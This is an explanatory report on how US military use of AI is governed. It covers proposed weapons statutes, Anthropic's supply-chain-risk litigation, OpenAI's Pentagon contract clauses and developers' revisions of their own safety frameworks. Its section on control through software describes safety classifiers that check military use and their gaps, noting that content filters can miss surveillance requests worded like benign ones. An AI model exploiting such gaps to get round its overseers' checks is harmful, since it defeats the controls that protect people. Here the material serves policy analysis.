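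Barack Obama extended the Army Field Manual's limits on interrogation to all US agencies on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, by signing Executive Order 13491. Any successor could have revoked the order. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to put the limits into law, through an amendment by John McCain, a Republican whose captors had tortured him in Vietnam, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat. The amendment became section 1045 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2016.

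Section 1045 does not list the permitted techniques. It limits interrogators to those in the field manual and leaves the department to revise the manual, under these conditions:

1. The department must review the manual every three years.
2. It must make sure that the techniques do not involve the use or threat of force.
3. It must publish any revision 30 days before the revision takes effect.

Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse, and in January 2017 newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order. Trump did not sign it. The statute may not have been what stopped him, since his defence secretary, James Mattis, opposed torture. But even if he had signed the draft, the limits on interrogation would have remained, because Congress had enacted them separately.

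The interrogation law had two advantages that the Senate draft lacks. First, Obama supported the limits and signed them into law, whereas the draft would constrain an administration that is trying to move faster. Congress can overcome that obstacle by using the annual defence act, as it did with Clinton in 1993. Second, an investigator can check whether a technique is in a published manual much more easily than whether a commander exercised an "appropriate" level of judgement.

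### Whether to codify the weapons rules

The events of 2026 are a good argument for a statute. A single presidential memorandum reopened a policy in place since 2012, and the military rewrote its targeting doctrine without telling the public. People in foreign war zones can rarely sue in American courts, so if Congress does not hold the department to a standard, probably no other outside body will.

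Those who want flexibility point out that the technology changes faster than Congress amends laws. The 2023 directive added the defence of uncrewed boats and aircraft to the exemptions in the 2012 version. A statute with only the 2012 exemptions might have left such craft without a quick defence until Congress amended it. Repealing the statutory ban on gay and lesbian troops took seventeen years, and a mistaken definition in a weapons law could get people killed much sooner than that. A president could also argue that rules on how commanders use a weapon in battle interfere with the conduct of a campaign, which Chief Justice Chase said Congress has no power to do. Rules on design, testing and purchase are less open to that objection.

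Copying the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute would still let the department decide what was appropriate, as it decided for a time what "homosexual orientation" meant under the ban on gay troops. The draft's more specific requirements, that a weapon record how it chose a target and that an operator be able to stop it, would be harder to reinterpret because they leave less room for judgment. The ban on using AI to decide on a nuclear launch also seems suitable for a statute, because the case for it does not depend on how well the technology currently works.

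Congress could use the interrogation law as a model for combining the two. It could write the senior review, the records, the means of stopping a weapon and the nuclear ban into law, and leave the technical definitions to the directive. It could also require the department to publish changes to those definitions before they take effect, with a classified annex where necessary. This would delay changes by a month, though the law could allow an exception in an emergency. Congress and outside experts could then see a change like the deletion of the sentence about tank models before weapons makers relied on it.

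Someone would still have to check that weapons complied with the law, and the Senate draft gives much of this work to the department's office for operational testing. In its budget request that same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

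## Whether a contract can hold the military to its current AI policies

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone, but changing a signed contract normally requires the other party's consent. Companies that supply AI to the military have therefore tried to write limits on its use into their contracts. In 2026 the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, which had insisted on two limits of its own. The department then reached an agreement with OpenAI, which tied most of its limits to existing law and department policy.

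### The dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to an appeals-court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 it signed two-year agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes. Claude also ran on classified networks through software from Palantir, a defence contractor.

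*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) traces the dispute to a strategy memo that Hegseth issued in January 2026. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and told them to use models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military work. Anthropic's original contract had no such clause, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a comparison of the deals by the commentator thezvi. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and said its Pentagon contracts had never included either use.

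A contract allowing "any lawful use" would not have ruled out autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers when they might otherwise need a warrant to get it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" that the government considers some mass domestic surveillance legal. Anthropic also thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a person.

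The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military, and the disagreement was mostly about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The department also worried that a model under a supplier's control might refuse a task halfway through an operation.

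On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

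| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and Trump's order to all agencies | The designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Latest ruling | Judge Rita Lin found both unlawful on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, two to one, on 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it outside their Pentagon work | The department may remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work |
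| What comes next | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

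The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but read the statute in its own case as not requiring a bad motive. Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined him, as in the 2025 ruling on transgender troops. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports their holding that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would block work the department thought its contract allowed.

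Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters in practice because a department that knows about a restriction in advance can plan around it or buy from someone else, which it cannot do with a hidden fault. But a commander who needs the blocked function at short notice has a problem whether the cause is a known restriction or a hidden fault.

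Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to a summary of the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, which suggested to them that he had found the reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court appears not to have decided by early December.

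Even a complete victory in court would not give Anthropic the contract it wanted. The injunction Lin (2026) issued in March did not require the department to use Anthropic's products, and her August ruling left it free to switch suppliers lawfully. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to finishing the switch by September. Courts may protect a supplier from punishment for asking for limits, but the department can still refuse to buy on those terms.

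### What OpenAI's contract says

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company has published only parts of the contract, and the published clauses are narrower than the red lines.

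The opening clause lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The department decides what its operations require and writes many of the protocols, so the clause is more a permission than a limit.

The next sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore seems to be only as broad as the policy. It may be narrow even under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and not a person's control over each attack. The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions, but only those that already need a person's approval "under the same authorities".

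The contract then cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only for the requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment. The contract's sentence does not mention the directive's senior review or human-judgement standard.

Some of the rules behind the contract's intelligence clauses are easier to change than others. The department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and two intelligence statutes. It must also follow Executive Order 12333 and department directives, which the executive branch can change on its own. The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so the department could argue that it allows monitoring with some constraints. The contract also forbids using the AI for domestic law enforcement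 except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, a nineteenth-century statute that restricts the military's role in policing, and by other law.

OpenAI added two sentences on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's position. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The other records the department's understanding that this limit prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also says the department agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement.

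These additions are the strongest part of the published text because they describe forbidden conduct in the contract's own words. The recorded understanding would also make it awkward for the department to claim later that purchased data did not count. Tillipman is more doubtful because the prohibition begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving interpretation to the government. The prohibition also covers only intentional surveillance, so the department could argue that it does not apply to information about Americans found during some other task.

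### The directive is rewritten tomorrow

OpenAI says the military must keep to current standards even if the government later relaxes them, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". That phrase appears in the company's explanation of the contract but not in the clauses it has published. An unpublished clause may say the same thing, but Tillipman notes that nobody can assess how the contract would hold the military to current standards without seeing the full agreement.

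Suppose Hegseth signs a new directive that shortens testing and lets software choose targets as long as an operator can call off the attack. An officer then wants to use OpenAI's model to pick targets for a group of drones.

| Contract term | If the contract follows current policy | If the contract keeps the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | Allows it unless a law forbids it | The same |
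| No directing of weapons where policy requires human control | No longer applies | Applies only if "human judgment" in the 2023 directive counts as "human control" |
| Testing before deployment | The new, shorter tests are enough | The system must pass tests that meet the 2023 standard |
| No intentional surveillance of Americans | Still applies, but has no bearing on the drones | The same |

Which column is right depends on how a court reads the contract. American courts usually presume that a contract incorporates the law as it stood at signing, unless the wording indicates that later changes apply, and this presumption favours OpenAI. But the ban on directing weapons applies "in any case where" policy requires human control, which seems to call for checking the policy each time someone uses the system. The date in the testing sentence could also count against the company, because it suggests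 that the parties knew how to tie the contract to one version of a policy and did so only for testing.

Testing is therefore the weapons requirement most likely to survive the rewrite. It could delay the officer by months and might stop him if the model did badly. But once the model passed, the testing sentence would not require anyone to approve its targets.

The department would be the first to interpret the contract, and events might go like this:

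1. Department lawyers conclude that the new directive allows the use, and the officer goes ahead.
2. OpenAI finds out, if its monitoring or its staff on the project pick it up.
3. The company objects. If the department disagrees, the company can block the requests with its own software, bring a legal claim, or end the contract on the ground that the department broke it.
4. If there is a claim, a judge or another arbiter decides what the contract meant, probably months or years after the attack.

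Ending the contract is a blunt response that comes after the attack and withdraws the model from every other task, including ones OpenAI supports. The department may also refuse to stop using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

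### Amendments the public cannot check

The department and a supplier can also agree to change a contract without telling anyone. OpenAI negotiated the additions of 2 March in a few days and made them public to answer its critics. Neither party would have much reason to publicise an amendment that loosened the terms.

A freedom-of-information lawsuit made some of the contract papers public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the deals with all four companies. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence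 about those companies because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely turn down a request, but whether that version was signed is disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an early draft and said the company had rejected the wording, the department had removed it, and the signed contract did not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the disputed wording was the signed contract. Hours later,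 after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to look into it.

TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a department representative later said the phrase appears in no active contract. OpenAI and the department could settle the matter by publishing the signed text. Even by their account, the department proposed the wording, which fits Hegseth's January instruction to avoid models with supplier restrictions.

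### Why the usual remedy is money

Most federal contracts let the government end them whenever it decides that this is in its interest, a power called termination for convenience. The government developed this power largely to get out of war contracts when the fighting stopped. It normally pays for the work done, a reasonable profit on that work, and some of the costs of winding up, but not the profit the supplier expected from the rest of the contract. A department that dislikes a limit in its contract can therefore leave fairly cheaply, so the contract loses much of its power to bind later leaders.

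Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government must generally keep working and claim money later, but the AI agreements may work differently. The 2025 deal with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a form of agreement outside most of the usual procurement rules. In an other transaction, the parties negotiate their own rights to end the agreement and their own procedure for disputes. OpenAI has not said which form its classified agreement takes. If it is part of the company's two-year deal of July 2025, its limits will expire with that deal in mid-2027 unless the parties extend them.

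The government has a further defence that a private customer lacks, called the sovereign acts doctrine. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department. Another government body, the Railroad Administration, then banned shipping silk by freight. The silk arrived late, after its price had fallen, and the merchant sued for his loss. The Supreme Court ruled that the government does not have to pay when its "public and general" acts as a sovereign obstruct a particular contract.

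*United States v. Winstar* (1996) limited that defence. During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising to let them count an accounting asset called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, which left many of the banks with too little capital. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts. Justice David Souter reasoned in the lead opinion that Congress remained free to change the law, but that the government had promised to bear the cost if it did. The new law stayed in force, and Glendale Federal, one of the banks in the case, eventually won about $381 million.

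An AI supplier could ask the department for the kind of promise the banks received, to follow the 2023 directive or pay if it did not. The sovereign acts doctrine would probably not excuse the department just because it had rewritten the directive, because a looser directive would let the military do more without preventing it from keeping a promise to do less. A statute requiring all military AI to carry out every lawful order would give the department a better defence, unless a court decided that Congress had aimed the statute at the government's own contracts.

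The laws that let companies sue the government over contracts generally allow judges to award damages, but not to order officials to carry out the contract. If a supplier argues instead that a use the contract forbids infringed its copyright, 28 U.S.C. 1498 also provides only compensation.

Damages were a better remedy for the banks than they would be for an AI developer, because the banks could show what the broken promise had cost them. If the military used OpenAI's model for forbidden surveillance and paid its bills on time, the company would lose no revenue and would struggle to put a dollar figure on the damage to its reputation. The people under surveillance would suffer the real harm, but they did not sign the contract and usually could not sue under it. The parties could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, though the published clauses do not set one. The sum would have to be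 very large to influence a department with a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Control through software

A supplier that runs its own model can stop a forbidden use as it happens, without waiting for a judge. OpenAI relies heavily on this ability. Its model runs only in the cloud, and the company has not agreed to install it on weapons or other equipment in the field. OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check how people are using the model. Company staff with security clearances also work on the project.

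Tillipman thinks OpenAI's filters may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. They would also keep blocking the same requests even if the department rewrote its directive.

Technical safeguards have gaps, however. A model that runs only in the cloud can help choose targets that someone else then attacks, even if, as OpenAI argues, it cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the weapon itself. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran, according to The Intercept. Amodei said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Filters also screen requests by their content, and an analyst who asks for a summary of someone's movements may type much the same words whether the person is a foreign spy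 or an American protester.

This kind of control may also count against the supplier legally. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude as support for calling the company a risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes the former officials' warning that no company can keep a promise of safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The ruling does not go quite that far, since it also rested on an unresolved dispute about what Anthropic's contract allowed. OpenAI has the department's written agreement, which should help, but the same dispute could arise if its filters blocked a use the department considered lawful. The published clauses do not settle Tillipman's question of whether the company's control of its safety stack or the department's right to all lawful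 uses would then prevail.

NSPM-11, the June memorandum in which Trump ordered the new weapons directive, also contains provisions against suppliers disabling or modifying AI systems that the government uses, and provisions on ending contracts. A presidential memorandum cannot amend a contract that a company has already signed, but officials must follow it when they negotiate new terms or decide whether to renew old ones. A ban on modifying systems would be a problem for OpenAI, whose safeguards depend on its freedom to update classifiers. If an update made the model refuse something it had done the day before, the department could treat the update as a banned modification even though OpenAI would consider it maintenance.

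The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a contract clause that would go further by forbidding AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

A supplier's bargaining power depends on how easily the department can replace it. Altman told his staff that he hoped good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. When the department stopped buying from Anthropic, it reached agreements with three competitors. One company's refusal therefore gives the department little reason to change its policy. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, the department would find those limits much harder to avoid.

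Leaving the matter to suppliers raises a democratic objection, because voters did not choose the executives who decide what a safety filter blocks. Those executives also cannot know everything about an operation. Altman seemed to accept some of this when he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." But the democratic objection also applies to limits that a company and the department negotiate in private, and to the decision to remove them.

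OpenAI now says it wants Congress involved. In principles published in July, it said companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. It was still unclear in late November which uses it had in mind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

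## How AI developers amend and drop their own safety commitments

An AI developer can change its safety framework without any outsider's agreement, whereas the Pentagon and a supplier must normally both agree to change their contract. A safety framework sets out how the developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. In the fifth version, which took effect in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough.

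### How a framework works

In a typical framework, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds for such safeguards. A model reaches one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards against this include software that blocks dangerous requests, limits on which users can get exemptions, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

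The threshold for automated research is harder to define. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, their effective computing grows 9-fold a year. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

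Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold in its safety policy. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk assessment and any decision to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same danger, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

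The same two officers propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust elects some directors, but the policy gives it no veto over amendments. The board could therefore abolish the trust's right to approve risky decisions even if the trustees objected. Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of changes no later than the day the changes take effect, so outsiders may get no advance warning.

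### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

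By then the company had loosened several details. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and allowed itself six months between full assessments instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff. Anthropic justified this by saying that misuse by large numbers of users was a bigger danger than theft by a few insiders. That may be right, but the company made the change about a week before it had to meet the standard, when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

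The newsletter Obsolete reported the broken promise about ASL-4 when Opus 4 came out. It found that Anthropic's main page of past policy versions did not mention the change, although a marked-up document linked from that page did. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying it had a defined process for doing so. That process requires the board's approval, but everyone involved belongs to the company or its trust.

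Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and was a complete rewrite. The table shows the main changes and later refinements up to version 3.4.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped or narrowed** | | |
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
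| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed from this policy |
| **Turned into recommendations for the whole industry** | | |
| Protecting weights from theft by hostile states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended |
| Automated AI research | Make a case that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Recommended |
| **Kept** | | |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | In place since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain them whatever competitors do |
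| **Added** | | |
| Risk Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall assessment every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding |
| Matching competitors | None | A significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar |
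| Outside review | Some expert advice | Required if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information |

Anthropic still covers nuclear risks in a separate document that it wrote to comply with new laws on frontier AI (Anthropic, 2026), so their removal matters less than it may seem.

### Clauses tied to competitors

Even the early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how these widened. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From October 2024 it was enough that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent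 safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under Version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and promises more in two situations. If it is close to having a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

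Neither promise covers the case that is probably most likely, in which several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but has not promised to.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added its own clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception because it applies only after a competitor has released such a system. But OpenAI judges whether the competitor's safeguards are comparable, and it may know little about them.

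### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic (2026) argued that its old policy had partly worked. Having to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also argued that three problems had become serious.

The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the safeguards for the higher levels looked too demanding for one company. RAND had described its top standard for protecting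 model weights, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said that defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily would defeat the purpose of the policy. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold reached if doing so would require it to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post. He acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. But he said he had always seen the original policy as a first version, and that he would expect any new method of managing risk to change fundamentally as people learned from it. The policy's text had always allowed amendments. He thought the company had made its early commitments with too little information to choose them well. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he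 is not neutral, but he had written publicly about such escape clauses before version 3.0.

### Whether readers had a promise to rely on

Critics objected that Anthropic's employees had presented the pause as a commitment, though they did not dispute that the company could amend its policy. thezvi quotes an online exchange in which someone complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

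Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That distinction is correct, but it would have given little comfort to a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop at the line. The written exchange is better evidence than Habryka's memory of private conversations, though the two agree. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people who had made important plans because of a promise. The most likely examples would be people who chose an employer partly because of the policy, and they may have reasons not to say so publicly.

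Several critics nonetheless thought Anthropic was right to change course. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said the company should drop it and take the blame for breaking a promise. thezvi agreed that it was more honest to abandon the commitment openly in February than to break it quietly later, but expected the new one to excuse almost any release if a competitor was doing something similar.

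Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when needed, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its models added. They value the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to leave out. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

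Their reassurance rests partly on never having expected Anthropic to pause. Removing the promise changed little for readers who had always doubted it. Those who had believed it lost the most, and they have the best reason to doubt the company's next promise.

### Anthropic reaches a threshold

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in a document for investors that it "may imminently meet" the new policy's automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company amended the document to say it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said that this model probably fell short of the threshold.

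Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not have trained or released models past such a threshold without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, unless it used its exception for competitors. Under version 3.4, it must carry out a list of projects, including research into far stronger security, complete records of its important AI development work, and systematic checks on how its models behave. The list does not require it to stop training or releasing models while it completes them. The promise to delay would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no other developer was close, which would be hard to find while OpenAI was releasing models of similar strength.

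Anthropic had revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July version excluded a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. The company declared the threshold met within five months, even though the revisions could have helped it delay doing so. This fits the argument that a company admits danger more readily when the admission does not force it to stop. Another possible explanation is the share sale, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits.

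The founders also told investors that safe development might require them to slow the growth of their models' abilities, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's. The founders did not commit to a date or a measure.

### Why competition undermines a promise to wait

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

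Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a model that needs six more months of safety work. The market for such models is worth a total of £10 billion to them over the next few years. If both wait or both release now, they share it equally. If only one releases now, it earns £9 billion and the other earns £1 billion. Each unsafe release costs each company an expected £3 billion, because it raises the chance of an accident that would bring a crackdown on the whole industry. The table gives the results in billions of pounds.

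| | Birch waits | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder −2, Birch 6 |
| **Alder releases now** | Alder 6, Birch −2 | Alder −1, Birch −1 |

If Birch waits, Alder earns £6 billion by releasing and £5 billion by waiting. If Birch releases, Alder loses £1 billion by releasing and £2 billion by waiting. Alder is therefore £1 billion better off releasing whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. Both release and each loses £1 billion, but if both had waited, each would have earned £5 billion.

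A promise to wait helps only if breaking it costs more than that £1 billion, whether through fines or through the loss of staff or customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the second kind of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He offers no figures, and the effect would have to be strong to outweigh the profits from an early release.

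The developers could also make their promises depend on each other. If Alder knew that Birch would release as soon as Alder did, it would be choosing between 5 for waiting and −1 for releasing, and would wait. Anthropic's clauses about competitors are an attempt at this. The approach works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its clauses apply.

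The example explains why a company would break its promise, but not why breaking it would make the world safer. If Birch releases and Alder waits, there is one unsafe model on the market instead of two, and the expected cost of an accident to each company is £3 billion instead of £6 billion. Anthropic therefore needs a further argument. It argues that a careful developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research, while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be true, but it is very hard to test, and the company judging it earns more if it decides to go ahead.

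### Dropped limits on military use

Developers have also withdrawn promises about who may use their models. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. It then replaced the ban with broader wording that still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The Intercept noticed and reported the change. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national-security work, such as tools to protect software from attack, fitted its mission.

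In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of employees protested its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. In February 2025, it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. It promised instead to use human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development.

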